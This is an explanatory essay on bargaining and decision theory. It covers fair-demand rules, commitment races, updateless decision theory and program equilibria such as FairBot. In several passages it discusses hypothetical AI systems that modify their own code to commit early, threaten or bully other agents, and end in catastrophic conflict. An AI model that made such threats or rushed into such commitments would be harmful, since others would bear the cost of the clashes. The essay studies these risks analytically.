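He sees no good reason to assume that the demander will best-respond to *f*. The responder avoids adjusting *f* to suit the demander, because doing so would make it easy to exploit. The demander can reason the same way. If it expects many responders to give in to a fixed demand, it may fix a high one regardless of what any particular responder would do.

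The rule is vulnerable to this because it leaves the demander almost indifferent between asking for $5 and asking for $9. Suppose the responder accepts a demand for $9 often enough for the demander to average $4.90. If the demander is sure of this, it will ask for $5. But if it thinks there is a chance *g* that the responder accepts anything, it expects asking for $9 to yield 9*g* + 4.9(1 − *g*) dollars. This is more than $5 when *g* is above about 2.4%, so a demander who thinks even one responder in forty accepts anything should ask for $9.

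A responder who always refuses such demands would deter the same demander unless *g* were above 5/9. Accepting one time in three is a compromise that deters the demander as long as *g* is below 1/3. But the less often the responder accepts, the more both players lose when someone demands $9 anyway. If the responder also refuses demands for $6 more often, both lose more in honest disagreements too. Yudkowsky's limit is the best choice only if demanders know they are facing it.

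### Samin's answer

DiGiovanni and Samin discussed this again in 2026. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni recommended research on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. He wrote that one advantage of these changes is that the agents don't have to agree on what is fair. Samin replied that smart agents who follow logical decision theories should solve this problem anyway, and referred him to the probabilistic rule.

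Samin's case depends on how such an agent treats commitments. If the demander has committed to asking for $9, the responder should still accept with a probability slightly below 5/9, as it would without the commitment. The responder doesn't have to take the commitment as given, even if it knows the commitment came first. So the demander gains nothing by committing early, and an agent capable enough to see this won't do it.

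Samin gives the same answer about boulders. A driver should swerve if a boulder rolls into the road by itself, because swerving won't make more boulders roll into the road. But if somebody turned into a boulder because they expected some drivers to swerve, that is a threat, even if they never thought about this driver in particular. Samin adds that an agent can decide differently if some way of deciding encourages others to become boulders. An agent that knows nothing about what the other side stands to gain should refuse to give in.

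Samin allows that agents may have different ideas of fairness. If their standards are fairly close, they will still reach a deal most of the time, and a demander's mistake usually won't cause a disaster. He expects the responder to have to refuse very rarely, because others will look at its policy, see that threatening it isn't worthwhile, and leave it alone.

DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that a demander who knows the responder's policy would be foolish to threaten. The demander may have chosen its policy while expecting a different kind of responder.

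They agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the demander's policy depends on the responder's actual policy or only on a guess about it. If the demander has read the responder's policy and adjusts to it, Samin is right and nobody asks for $9. If the demander fixed its demand on a guess, the responder's policy can reduce the loss but can't change the demand, and the two still lose an average of $4.44 out of $10.

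Samin's remark about boulders helps with deterrence in general, because a reputation for refusing artificial boulders gives people less reason to become one. But once a responder meets a demander who has already guessed wrong, this reputation has failed to deter that demander, much as a refuser's reputation has failed to deter a blackmailer whose letter has arrived.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni gives a reason why even a capable demander might not look at its opponent's policy before choosing its own. Suppose Bob can look at Alice's policy first. If her policy can detect that he looked, she has an incentive to demand more from him, because somebody who looks first is probably planning to adjust to what he finds. Bob may therefore prefer to choose without looking, even at the risk that their demands will be incompatible. Alice can also demand more if Bob doesn't look but chooses a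 policy that lowers his demand whenever the two demands are incompatible.

Bob might not look for this reason, but that doesn't show that he usually won't. Whether he looks depends on what Alice can detect, how much he would lose in a clash, and how likely he thinks she is to give in. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, and that fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because more kinds of agents will accept them. But he thinks the argument for the Fair Policy justifies less confidence than its supporters have.

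### Why the decision theory does not settle the share

Samin's agents follow logical decision theories, so it is natural to ask whether these theories recommend a fair demand by themselves. In the game with written numbers, they tell A to choose the output of its algorithm that leads to the best result. Which output that is depends on what A believes about B:

| What A believes about B | A's best demand |
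|---|---|
| B gives the best reply to whatever A demands | 9 |
| B runs the same algorithm and will name the same number | 5 |
| B follows Yudkowsky's rule and thinks A's fair share is 5 | 5 |
| B follows Yudkowsky's rule and thinks A's fair share is 4 | 4 |
| B has already fixed a demand of 8 | 2 |

An agent could follow FDT perfectly and write down any of these numbers. FDT recommends 5 if A and B run the same algorithm, because A is then choosing for both. In most other cases, A also needs an accurate idea of how B's demand depends on A's.

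DiGiovanni points out that two agents can accept the same decision theory and still reason differently about a particular bargain. They may describe the problem differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also face a high-stakes bargain before they are especially capable in general. These points count against a reply that supporters of the Fair Policy might make, that capable agents will all reason the same way, so an agent that decides to be fair can conclude that the others have too.

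Competition between agents won't necessarily make them more alike. The best way for an agent to bargain depends on its opponents, so two agents that faced different opponents may both have been right to learn different habits. An agent whose opponents always accepted will have learned to ask for $9, while one that faced Yudkowsky's responders will have learned to ask for $5.

An agent may even have an incentive to reason differently from its opponent. If A's decision to ask for $9 would mean that B does the same, A should ask for $5. But if A can reason differently, so that its choice no longer implies B's, and is confident that B will expect this and ask for less, A may prefer to do so and ask for $9.

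A commenter on DiGiovanni's article suggested that A might instead read B's program and find that B refuses large demands, or learn that most agents do. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities were important. But B could also read A's program, find that A always demands $9, and conclude that it should accept $1. If B thinks it might meet agents committed to high demands, insisting on a fair share from everyone is risky for B too.

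The same commenter argued that causal decision theorists would bind themselves to behave like followers of LDT, since those who didn't would end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni replied that causal decision theorists gain only from commitments that others can see before they act. Suppose B will fix its demand before it can see A's commitment, and A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will ask for $1 and a 30% chance that it will ask for $5. Asking for $9 is worth $6.30 to A on average and asking for $5 is worth $5, so an unseen commitment to ask for the fair $5 would cost A $1.30 on average.

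A could try to estimate these probabilities from B's past behaviour, but DiGiovanni doubts that this evidence would be enough. B made its earlier choices with different beliefs about its opponents, probably for lower stakes, and may have changed its mind since. He thinks it more realistic to expect several groups of rational agents, with the members of each group reasoning alike. An agent could then predict members of its own group by asking what it would do itself, but this could mislead it about everyone else.

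## Two agents who each try to commit first

DiGiovanni's Bob had a reason to fix his demand without looking at Alice's policy, and Alice has the same reason. If both do so, neither adjusts to the other, and their demands may be incompatible.

A game with only two possible demands shows what can go wrong. A and B are dividing 100. Each commits to demanding 60 or 40 before learning what the other has done. If they choose differently, both get what they asked for. If both ask for 40, they share the remaining 20 equally. If both ask for 60, their commitments clash because the demands add up to more than 100, and both get nothing.

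| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A demands 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a mild form of Chicken. If B sees that A has committed to 60, B does best to ask for 40, so each wants to commit first and have the other see it. Now suppose neither can see the other's commitment, and B demands 60 with probability *p*. A expects 60(1 − *p*) from demanding 60 and 50 − 10*p* from demanding 40. These are equal when *p* is 0.2, so in the equilibrium where both randomize, each demands 60 a fifth of the time, they clash 4% of the time, and each expects 48.

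The 4% chance of a clash depends on accurate beliefs. If each agent wrongly puts the other's chance of demanding 60 at 0.1, demanding 60 seems to be worth 54 and demanding 40 only 49, so both demand 60 and get nothing. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, but a small error in those beliefs raises the chance of a clash from 4% to 100%. If both instead overestimate the chance at 0.3, both demand 40 and receive 50, more than they expect in the equilibrium.

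### Bullies and cowards

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that some agents will rush into commitments before they know enough to choose them well. He calls these agents consequentialists, by which he means only agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the present situation came about.

1. A consequentialist will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, so it is a bully.
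2. It will also give in to a credible threat if resisting would cost more, even if the other side only made the threat because it expected this. So it is a coward too.
3. When two such agents meet, the one that committed earlier can largely control what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as possible.
4. An agent that commits early knows less about the world and about other agents. It may choose badly, and two agents that commit in ignorance of each other can cause a disaster for both.

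Concern for reputation can interrupt this at the second step. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money today because giving in would invite more demands tomorrow. Kokotajlo thinks this concern keeps most everyday conflicts under control, but that it may fail when the stakes are high enough. In the third step, "earlier" is relative to what each agent has learned, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the others at its own pace and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far.

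He compares the race to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or let the prize grow. Both gain if they keep going for a long time, but each would like to stop just before the other does. Similarly, consequentialists would all do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest.

People seldom get into this kind of trouble, partly because they find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An artificial agent might be able to commit just by altering its code, and others might be able to verify that it had. Kokotajlo also thinks some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against than people and might care less about their reputations. He doesn't regard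 disaster as the default outcome and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, both commitments are defensive. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Perhaps one counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, discover the difference and end up in an all-out war.

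Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed their solution in 1975. It starts with the most that each player could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than having no deal. Call these amounts m₁ and m₂. The solution is the best agreement that gives both players the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Nash's rule both give two players 50 each when they are just dividing 100. But suppose two farmers share a well that yields 100 litres a day. Farmer A can use any amount, farmer B can use at most 50 litres, and neither gets any water without an agreement. Nash's rule gives them 50 litres each, because that division maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A twice as much as B, 66.7 litres to 33.3, because A could have used up to 100 litres and B only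 50.

If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they ask for 116.7 litres between them. Each asks only for what it considers fair and regards the other as a bully. If they swapped standards, they would ask for only 83.3 litres, and their demands would not conflict. The first case is disastrous because the punishment is heavy. If B instead accepted A's demand with a probability just below 75%, as Yudkowsky's rule prescribes, they would lose about a quarter of the water on average.

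A defensive commitment can also fail because the other side loses track of it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One of them makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. But the bomber momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores the threat, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire his disposition, but irrational to act on it when the bomber demanded the coconut.

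### When economists' bargainers clash

Kokotajlo's agents clash because they didn't know enough when they committed. Economists had already asked whether bargainers who fully understand the risk of a clash might still take it. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Vincent Crawford modeled Schelling's idea that bargainers compete to bind themselves. Two bargainers decide at the same time whether to attempt a commitment. Each then learns privately how much they would lose by backing down, and if their positions are incompatible, each decides whether to back down.

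To adapt the 60/40 game to this, suppose a player who has committed to 60 then learns that they would lose 50 by backing down, with probability 1/3, or only 5, with probability 2/3. A player who backs down, or who never tried to commit, accepts 40 if the opponent insists on 60. If neither player insists, they split the 100 equally.

If both commit to 60, a player with the high cost stands firm. A player with the low cost backs down, expecting 41.7 from doing so and 40 from standing firm. They clash one time in nine, when both costs are high, and each player's average payoff is 41.1. If only one player tries to commit, that player gets 60 and the other gets 40. If neither tries, each gets 50. Each player therefore does better by trying, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither tried.

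This depends on the other side having a good chance of backing down. If half of all players found that they would lose 50 by backing down, trying to commit against someone who was also trying would yield only 35 on average. It would then be better not to try and to take the 40.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen let each player demand any share up to the whole amount. Trying to commit slightly reduces a player's payoff, and an attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly remove any strategy that does worse than another strategy no matter what the opponent does. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them one player takes everything, and in the third the players clash with high probability. If attempts sometimes fail, the only remaining outcome is that both players try to commit, and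 they clash with probability *q*².

The possibility that a commitment will fail gives the weaker side a reason to attempt one too. Suppose A tries to commit to taking all 100. If A is certain to succeed, B gets nothing either way and may as well save the cost of trying. But if each side's attempt succeeds only 90% of the time, B might find A uncommitted. Ignoring the small cost, and assuming that two uncommitted players split the money equally, B averages 9.5 by also trying to commit to taking everything and only 5 by staying flexible. Both therefore try, and 81% of the time both succeed and their demands clash.

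In the 60/40 game, a player who gives way still gets 40. If a player whose commitment fails gives way, B would try to commit against a demand for 60 only if attempts succeeded less than a fifth of the time. Bargainers who want to avoid a clash therefore have a selfish reason to leave the other side a share that it would lose in a clash.

The players in these models weigh the risk of a clash before they commit, since they know how likely commitments are to hold. In Kokotajlo's race, the agents may have committed without considering that likelihood.

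### Information that harms the agent who gets it

Free information normally can't make a careful agent worse off on average, because the agent can ignore it. But in bargaining, it can hurt an agent if the other side knows the agent has it. Suppose B demands 60 a fifth of the time and 40 otherwise, and A secretly finds out B's demand before choosing its own. A then demands 40 when B demands 60 and 60 when B demands 40, which gives A an average of 56 instead of the 48 it could get without looking. But if B knows that A will look and adapt, B demands 60 every time and A gets 40. Looking therefore gains A 8 if B doesn't know about it and loses A 8 if B does, so A should look only if the chance that B knows is below one-half.

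One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that each agent could refuse to look at what the other does. A driver who wears a blindfold in Chicken can't see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw it away. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is itself rather like making a commitment, because the wearer commits to acting on existing beliefs and hopes the other side will notice and adapt. In the 60/40 game, two blindfolded players get the same results as before. They average 48 each if their beliefs are accurate, and get nothing if both underestimate the other's chance of demanding 60.

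Avoiding information about an opponent is also harder when an agent can work out the opponent's behaviour by thinking. The agent may discover that its opponent has probably committed to 60 by considering the opponent's incentives. If the opponent can predict that the agent will reach this conclusion and give way, the agent has lost 8 without observing anything.

### Making every commitment at once

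An agent can avoid many of these problems by becoming updateless, because learning about a threat then doesn't weaken its resolve. In a standard example called counterfactual mugging, somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, but after the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $100.

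A CDT agent that had not bound itself in advance would refuse to pay. An updateless agent pays because paying was part of the best policy before the toss. It applies the same reasoning to every other situation, so in effect it keeps all the promises it would have wanted to make at the outset about coins, blackmailers and the division of money, including promises it never considered. This is why Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making "a bunch of commitments all at once", and thinks consequentialists have a strong incentive to do it early.

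An updateless agent doesn't have to list these promises in advance. One commenter argued that this removes the need to hurry, since the agent can wait until a situation arises and then use all its intelligence to work out what it would have promised. Kokotajlo answered that somebody has to specify how much of the agent's present knowledge its imagined earlier self has. If the earlier self knows that a particular bully will make threats regardless, it will promise to give in, but if it knows too little, it will make promises that look stupid later. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

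Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* distinguishes several versions of UDT by how they choose. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose the agent has a copy, and one sees a red light while the other sees a green one. If both hunt a stag, each gets 10. An agent that hunts a hare gets 3 for certain, and one that hunts a stag alone gets nothing. If the agent expects to hunt a hare when it sees green, it does best to hunt a hare when it sees red, and vice versa, so both can end up hunting hares and getting only 3 each. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once and hunts a stag in both cases. This lets the agent coordinate with its copy, but it doesn't help two different agents coordinate when each chooses its own policy.

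### How long to think first

In the mugging example, it is obvious when the agent learns something, because the coin lands. But an agent can also learn by thinking. Suppose the mugger uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with an even digit counting as heads. An agent that works out that the digit is even before choosing a policy has the same reason to refuse as someone who has seen the coin land heads. So the agent shouldn't rely on some calculations when it chooses its policy. But it still has to do others to work out which policy is best.

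Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes a compromise.

1. The agent thinks for a short, fixed time.
2. Using the beliefs it has by then, it chooses a policy in the form of a program.
3. It keeps thinking, and the program uses the later results to choose an act.

The agent can therefore use what it learns later, but only in ways it judged good beforehand. In the mugging with pi, it chooses to pay as long as the first step ends before it can work out the digit. The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor did. The predictor can't repeat all the agent's thinking, but it can repeat the brief first step and see which policy the agent chose, so an agent that chose to take one box gets the million.

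Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick". Somebody has to choose when the first step ends. It should end late enough for the agent's beliefs to be sensible, but before the agent learns anything it would do better to ignore. He has no principled way to find that point. An agent that stops earlier can cooperate in more cases like the mugging, but has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He also doesn't know what would happen if two such agents met, but expects the answer to be very different if they ended the first step at different points.

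The 60/40 game shows why it is hard to choose when to commit. Suppose A's first guess is that B will demand 60 one time in ten, but the true figure, which A would find by thinking longer, is three times in ten. If A commits on the first guess, it demands 60 and expects 54 but averages 42. If A thinks longer and then demands 40, it averages 47. But if B notices that A is waiting and demands 60 because of it, A gets 40. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that B does this is below 5/7. A can't do this calculation before deciding whether to wait, because it needs the true figure, which it would learn only by waiting.

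In Dai's later version, UDT 2, the agent decides how long to think before choosing a policy, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that the agent's early beliefs must at least be good enough for it to recognise how poor they are. The best available theory for assigning probabilities to unfinished calculations gives almost no guarantees about beliefs after a short time.

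Each of two updateless agents would like to settle its policy before the other does, while understanding how the other will react. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A whole policy is harder to choose well than a single act, and the agents have less time to choose it. They also have an incentive to keep their policies simple so that others can predict them easily.

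Two updateless agents may start from quite different beliefs, even though both choose as if they had not yet learned anything. They may therefore fail to agree in the way people do in the veil of ignorance thought experiment, where people settle on fair rules without knowing which position in society they will have. People's expectations often match because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, so agents that set aside what they have learned lose their best reason to expect agreement.

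Letting the agents learn about each other only partly solves this. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that if they learn by playing many rounds, or by imagining them, they are playing a repeated game. According to the folk theorem, patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst payoff the others can force on them. Many of these outcomes are bad for everyone, and players can get stuck in one because each expects to be punished for leaving it.

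### Commitments that overlooked something

An agent that commits early may be wrong about a probability, as A was, or may not have thought of a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it hadn't thought of. Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, but the question also applies to the 60/40 game.

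Suppose B can predict A's policy perfectly and makes the first demand, which A sees before making its own. A expects B to ask for 40 if A's policy is to demand 60 whatever happens, so A adopts that policy to get 60. Then B demands 60. A now realizes for the first time that B might be "crazy", meaning that B demands 60 whatever A's policy is.

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery, demands 60 as planned, and gets nothing. An open-minded agent asks which policy it should have chosen at the start if it had known about this possibility. The answer depends on *c*, the probability it should have assigned at the start to facing a crazy opponent. It doesn't raise *c* after seeing B demand 60, since that would be ordinary updating. Evaluated at the start, a policy of always demanding 60 is worth 60(1 − *c*). Giving way is worth 40, because even a normal B would foresee it and demand 60. So A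 gives way if *c* is above 1/3. In the original Chicken, where a crash is much worse than swerving, Alice swerves if the probability is above 1/10.

A normal opponent can exploit this by demanding 60, which makes A think of crazy opponents and accept 40 when it could have had 60. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs. They describe a version that ignores a new possibility whenever considering it would let others exploit the agent, but they prefer the exploitable version. With *c* at 1/2, for example, giving way earns 40 on average, while ignoring crazy opponents to avoid exploitation earns only 30.

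LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the idea as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". This seems clearly better than sticking to a plan that rested on an oversight, but it doesn't tell A what *c* should have been. A could treat the two kinds of opponent as equally likely, or consider what sort of process might have produced B, and the two approaches could lead to opposite policies.

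The same race can also arise over when to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent may want to make itself closed-minded, for instance if other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict. It would then have to decide when to stop listening to new ideas, and it would have a reason to stop early.

### Why starting beliefs matter so much

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on these questions, argued in 2024 that updatelessness won't by itself prevent such races. An agent that lets its demand depend on what it learns about its opponent can avoid a clash, but also gives the opponent a way to influence its demand. If the agent instead learned everything first and then decided which information to use, that decision would depend on everything it had learned, so an opponent who could predict it would have the same influence as before.

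An agent's starting beliefs determine how much its demand should depend on such information. Suppose A and B must each fix a demand, and each thinks there is some chance that the other has already committed to 60. If the other has not, each expects it to predict the demand and make the best reply. The calculation is the same as for crazy opponents, so each demands 60 if it puts the chance of a prior commitment below 1/3, and 40 if it puts it higher.

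| A's estimate | B's estimate | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1/3 | 0, 0 |
| Below 1/3 | Above 1/3 | 60, 40 |
| Above 1/3 | Below 1/3 | 40, 60 |
| Above 1/3 | Above 1/3 | 50, 50 |

The threshold is higher than the 0.2 in the original game because an opponent who adapts takes 60 from anyone who asks for 40, which makes asking for 40 less attractive. In every row, both agents use the same decision theory and apply it correctly. Neither agent in the first row had any evidence against its estimate when it committed, though both may seem overconfident.

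Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't have to refuse or fear information, because it will respond to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that this doesn't settle which response the past self would have wanted. In the first row of the table, each agent could safely read the other's commitment, since it would demand 60 regardless, but reading it wouldn't prevent the clash.

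Soto also doubts that the problem will disappear as agents become more intelligent. As a Go program improves, it can beat humans more easily, but it gets no better at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents will find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share. Agents that commit entirely on the basis of their starting beliefs might not last long, but agents that always adapt might lose most of what they have to the stubborn ones.

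He does think practical solutions could help a lot. Agents might notice that some kinds of thinking are usually safe, and start with similar enough beliefs to coordinate. But he claims that this would depend on those agents and their beliefs, and that nobody has shown that all capable agents will be like them.

### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky doubts that the race would start. He told Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet an apparently committed opponent. A demander gains nothing by committing early against a responder who follows Yudkowsky's acceptance rule. Kokotajlo accepted this, because such a responder is not a consequentialist in his narrow sense. But he worried that people might build AI systems that follow textbook accounts of rationality, or that a system might bind itself while still immature.

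Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was "some basic structural issue" he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution would need, and did not claim to have derived one. His rule is a good answer for a responder who already has a standard of fairness, but two agents can still race to set that standard, as the farmers with the well did.

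Soto described how such a race might go. An opponent could check which share the responder considers fair, and punish the responder for any difference from the opponent's own standard. If the responder adapts to avoid the punishment, it ends up with the opponent's standard. Yudkowsky replied that a smart agent would refuse to reward an opponent for trying to be one step more sophisticated, so nobody would gain by trying. Soto thought that plenty of superintelligent agents could follow this policy, but asked why most of them would. An agent that expects others to simulate it and adapt has a reason to be stubborn, and a responder that refuses such an agent loses money too.

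Kokotajlo became fairly optimistic, though he still considered the problem one of his top priorities. An agent could put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had worked out good principles for bargaining. It could also learn from the norms human societies have developed. He pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries, because governments suppress it. Dai was less reassured, because AI systems that learn about bargaining from people might be no better at it than people are, and might face threats that human experience has not prepared anyone for.

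*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that agents are under little time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it simulates the other side, and it chooses when to do that. Until then, it can take as long as it likes to choose a sensible demand, at least if it doesn't use so much computing power that others can no longer predict it. Agents can also choose demands between the extremes and punish overlapping demands in proportion to the overlap.

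In the post's example, two agents share a pie and both commit to taking 51%. They start with 50% each. Each agent first destroys whatever the other has above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each. Their demands exceeded the pie by two points and they lost six points in total, which is still much better than a war. If both had demanded 60%, the same rule would have left them with 20% each.

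The post's author soon added that there might be a fatal flaw. If everyone makes an exception for opponents who committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception, an agent that makes such a commitment before finding out will win. Agents then have a reason to commit in ignorance again, even though the exception seems harmless because it can't have encouraged an opponent who didn't know about it. The author still thought that proportional punishment would stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

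Less destructive punishment would help agents who had already fixed their demands, but it could leave both sides slightly worse off if they knew about it when choosing what to demand. If two demands for 60 in the original game left each side with 20 instead of nothing, demanding 60 would be less risky, so in the new equilibrium each side would demand it a third of the time instead of a fifth. They would clash 11% of the time instead of 4%, and each would expect 46.7 instead of 48.

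## Programs that read each other before they act

Agents in a commitment race clash because each fixes a demand without knowing what the other has fixed. They would face less risk if one commitment could depend on the other, so that A could promise to take half if B's promise also left A half. A program game allows this. Each player submits a computer program, which receives the source code of the other player's program and then chooses a move.

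Each player still submits a program without having seen the other's. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) that this model avoids the question of how a program should reason, because only the people who submit the programs have to be rational. The dispute between CDT and its rivals hardly matters here, as with the submission in Dai's game, because submitting a text causes the other program's response.

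### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Dai's payoffs (5 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect) submit this program:

```
Input: this program's text, the other program's text
if the two texts are identical:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Both programs find a match and cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1 instead of 5. Dai's submitted CDT agent, which earned 6 in a blind draw, would earn 1 here.

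Preston McAfee published this idea in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz developed it into a general theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). But the program cooperates only with an opponent that matches it character for character. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in mathematical logic. The two original programs would therefore defect against each other.

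In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld observes that one extra space breaks the match. Rewording the rule as "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" also breaks it. If ten versions were equally common, each would cooperate with one opponent in ten and get an average payoff of only 1.4.

A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to anticipate each of them. Looser tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's text for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

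### Looking for a proof

It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does than to how its code is written. The obvious method is to run the other program, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither finishes.

FairBot, the program that LaVictoire and colleagues study, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their instructions. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

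1. If P is provable, it is also provable that each FairBot cooperates.
2. Each FairBot would then find the proof it is looking for and cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The formal system can carry out this reasoning from the two programs' texts. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in 2012. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

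But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 5 when it could have had 6 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse and didn't, but nobody thinks the person should infect friends in return.

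PrudentBot has another advantage. Among FairBots, an unconditional cooperator earns the same 5 as everyone else, so players have no reason to keep the test that protects them from defectors. Against PrudentBot, dropping the test reduces a player's payoff to 0.

FairBot can limit its search to proofs below a certain length and still cooperate with its copy if the limit is high enough. A harder problem is that some programs are very difficult to prove anything about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of a large neural network.

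### Running the opponent's program

Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work in 2019. His program needs no proofs:

```
Input: this program's text, the other program's text
with probability e:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the other program against this one
    and copy its move
```

Suppose both players submit it with *e* = 0.1. A's program has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it simulates B's program, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates A's, and so on. The chain ends the first time one of these programs cooperates without running a simulation. Each program above it in the chain then copies that move, so A's real program cooperates.

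Let T be the average number of programs in the chain, including the real one. The chain always contains the real program, which starts another chain of the same kind with probability 1 − *e*. So T = 1 + (1 − *e*)T, which gives T = 1/*e*. When *e* is 0.1, the average chain has ten programs, nine of them simulated. The chance that a chain has more than 50 programs is about 0.5%.

Now suppose B submits a different program, which cooperates with A's program with probability *q*. A's program then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*q*, and B averages 1.5 + 3.5*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, where B gets 5, so B has no reason to switch. B can get a little from A's blind cooperation by always defecting, and the choice of *e* balances this loss against the time that the simulations take:

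| *e* | Average number of programs in the chain | Average payoff from always defecting against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.05 |

With these payoffs, cooperation remains an equilibrium if *e* is at most 0.8. The program is also easy to write, and if it can run its opponent, it works even when nobody can interpret that opponent.

It doesn't work well with three players, because each program would have to simulate two others. With *e* at 0.1, every program would start 1.8 simulations on average, so the tenth level alone would contain about 357.

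Simulating one opponent at random isn't always enough, as Cooper and colleagues show with a three-player game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If only player 2 defects, she gets 11, or 8 if player 1 takes 3 from her. She gets less than 6 only if player 1 takes 3 from her and player 3 also defects, which leaves her with 5. But then player 1 must work out which of the two defectors is only punishing the other.

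Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each program can then run all the others at shallower levels, and the process is guaranteed to end.

### What programs can enforce

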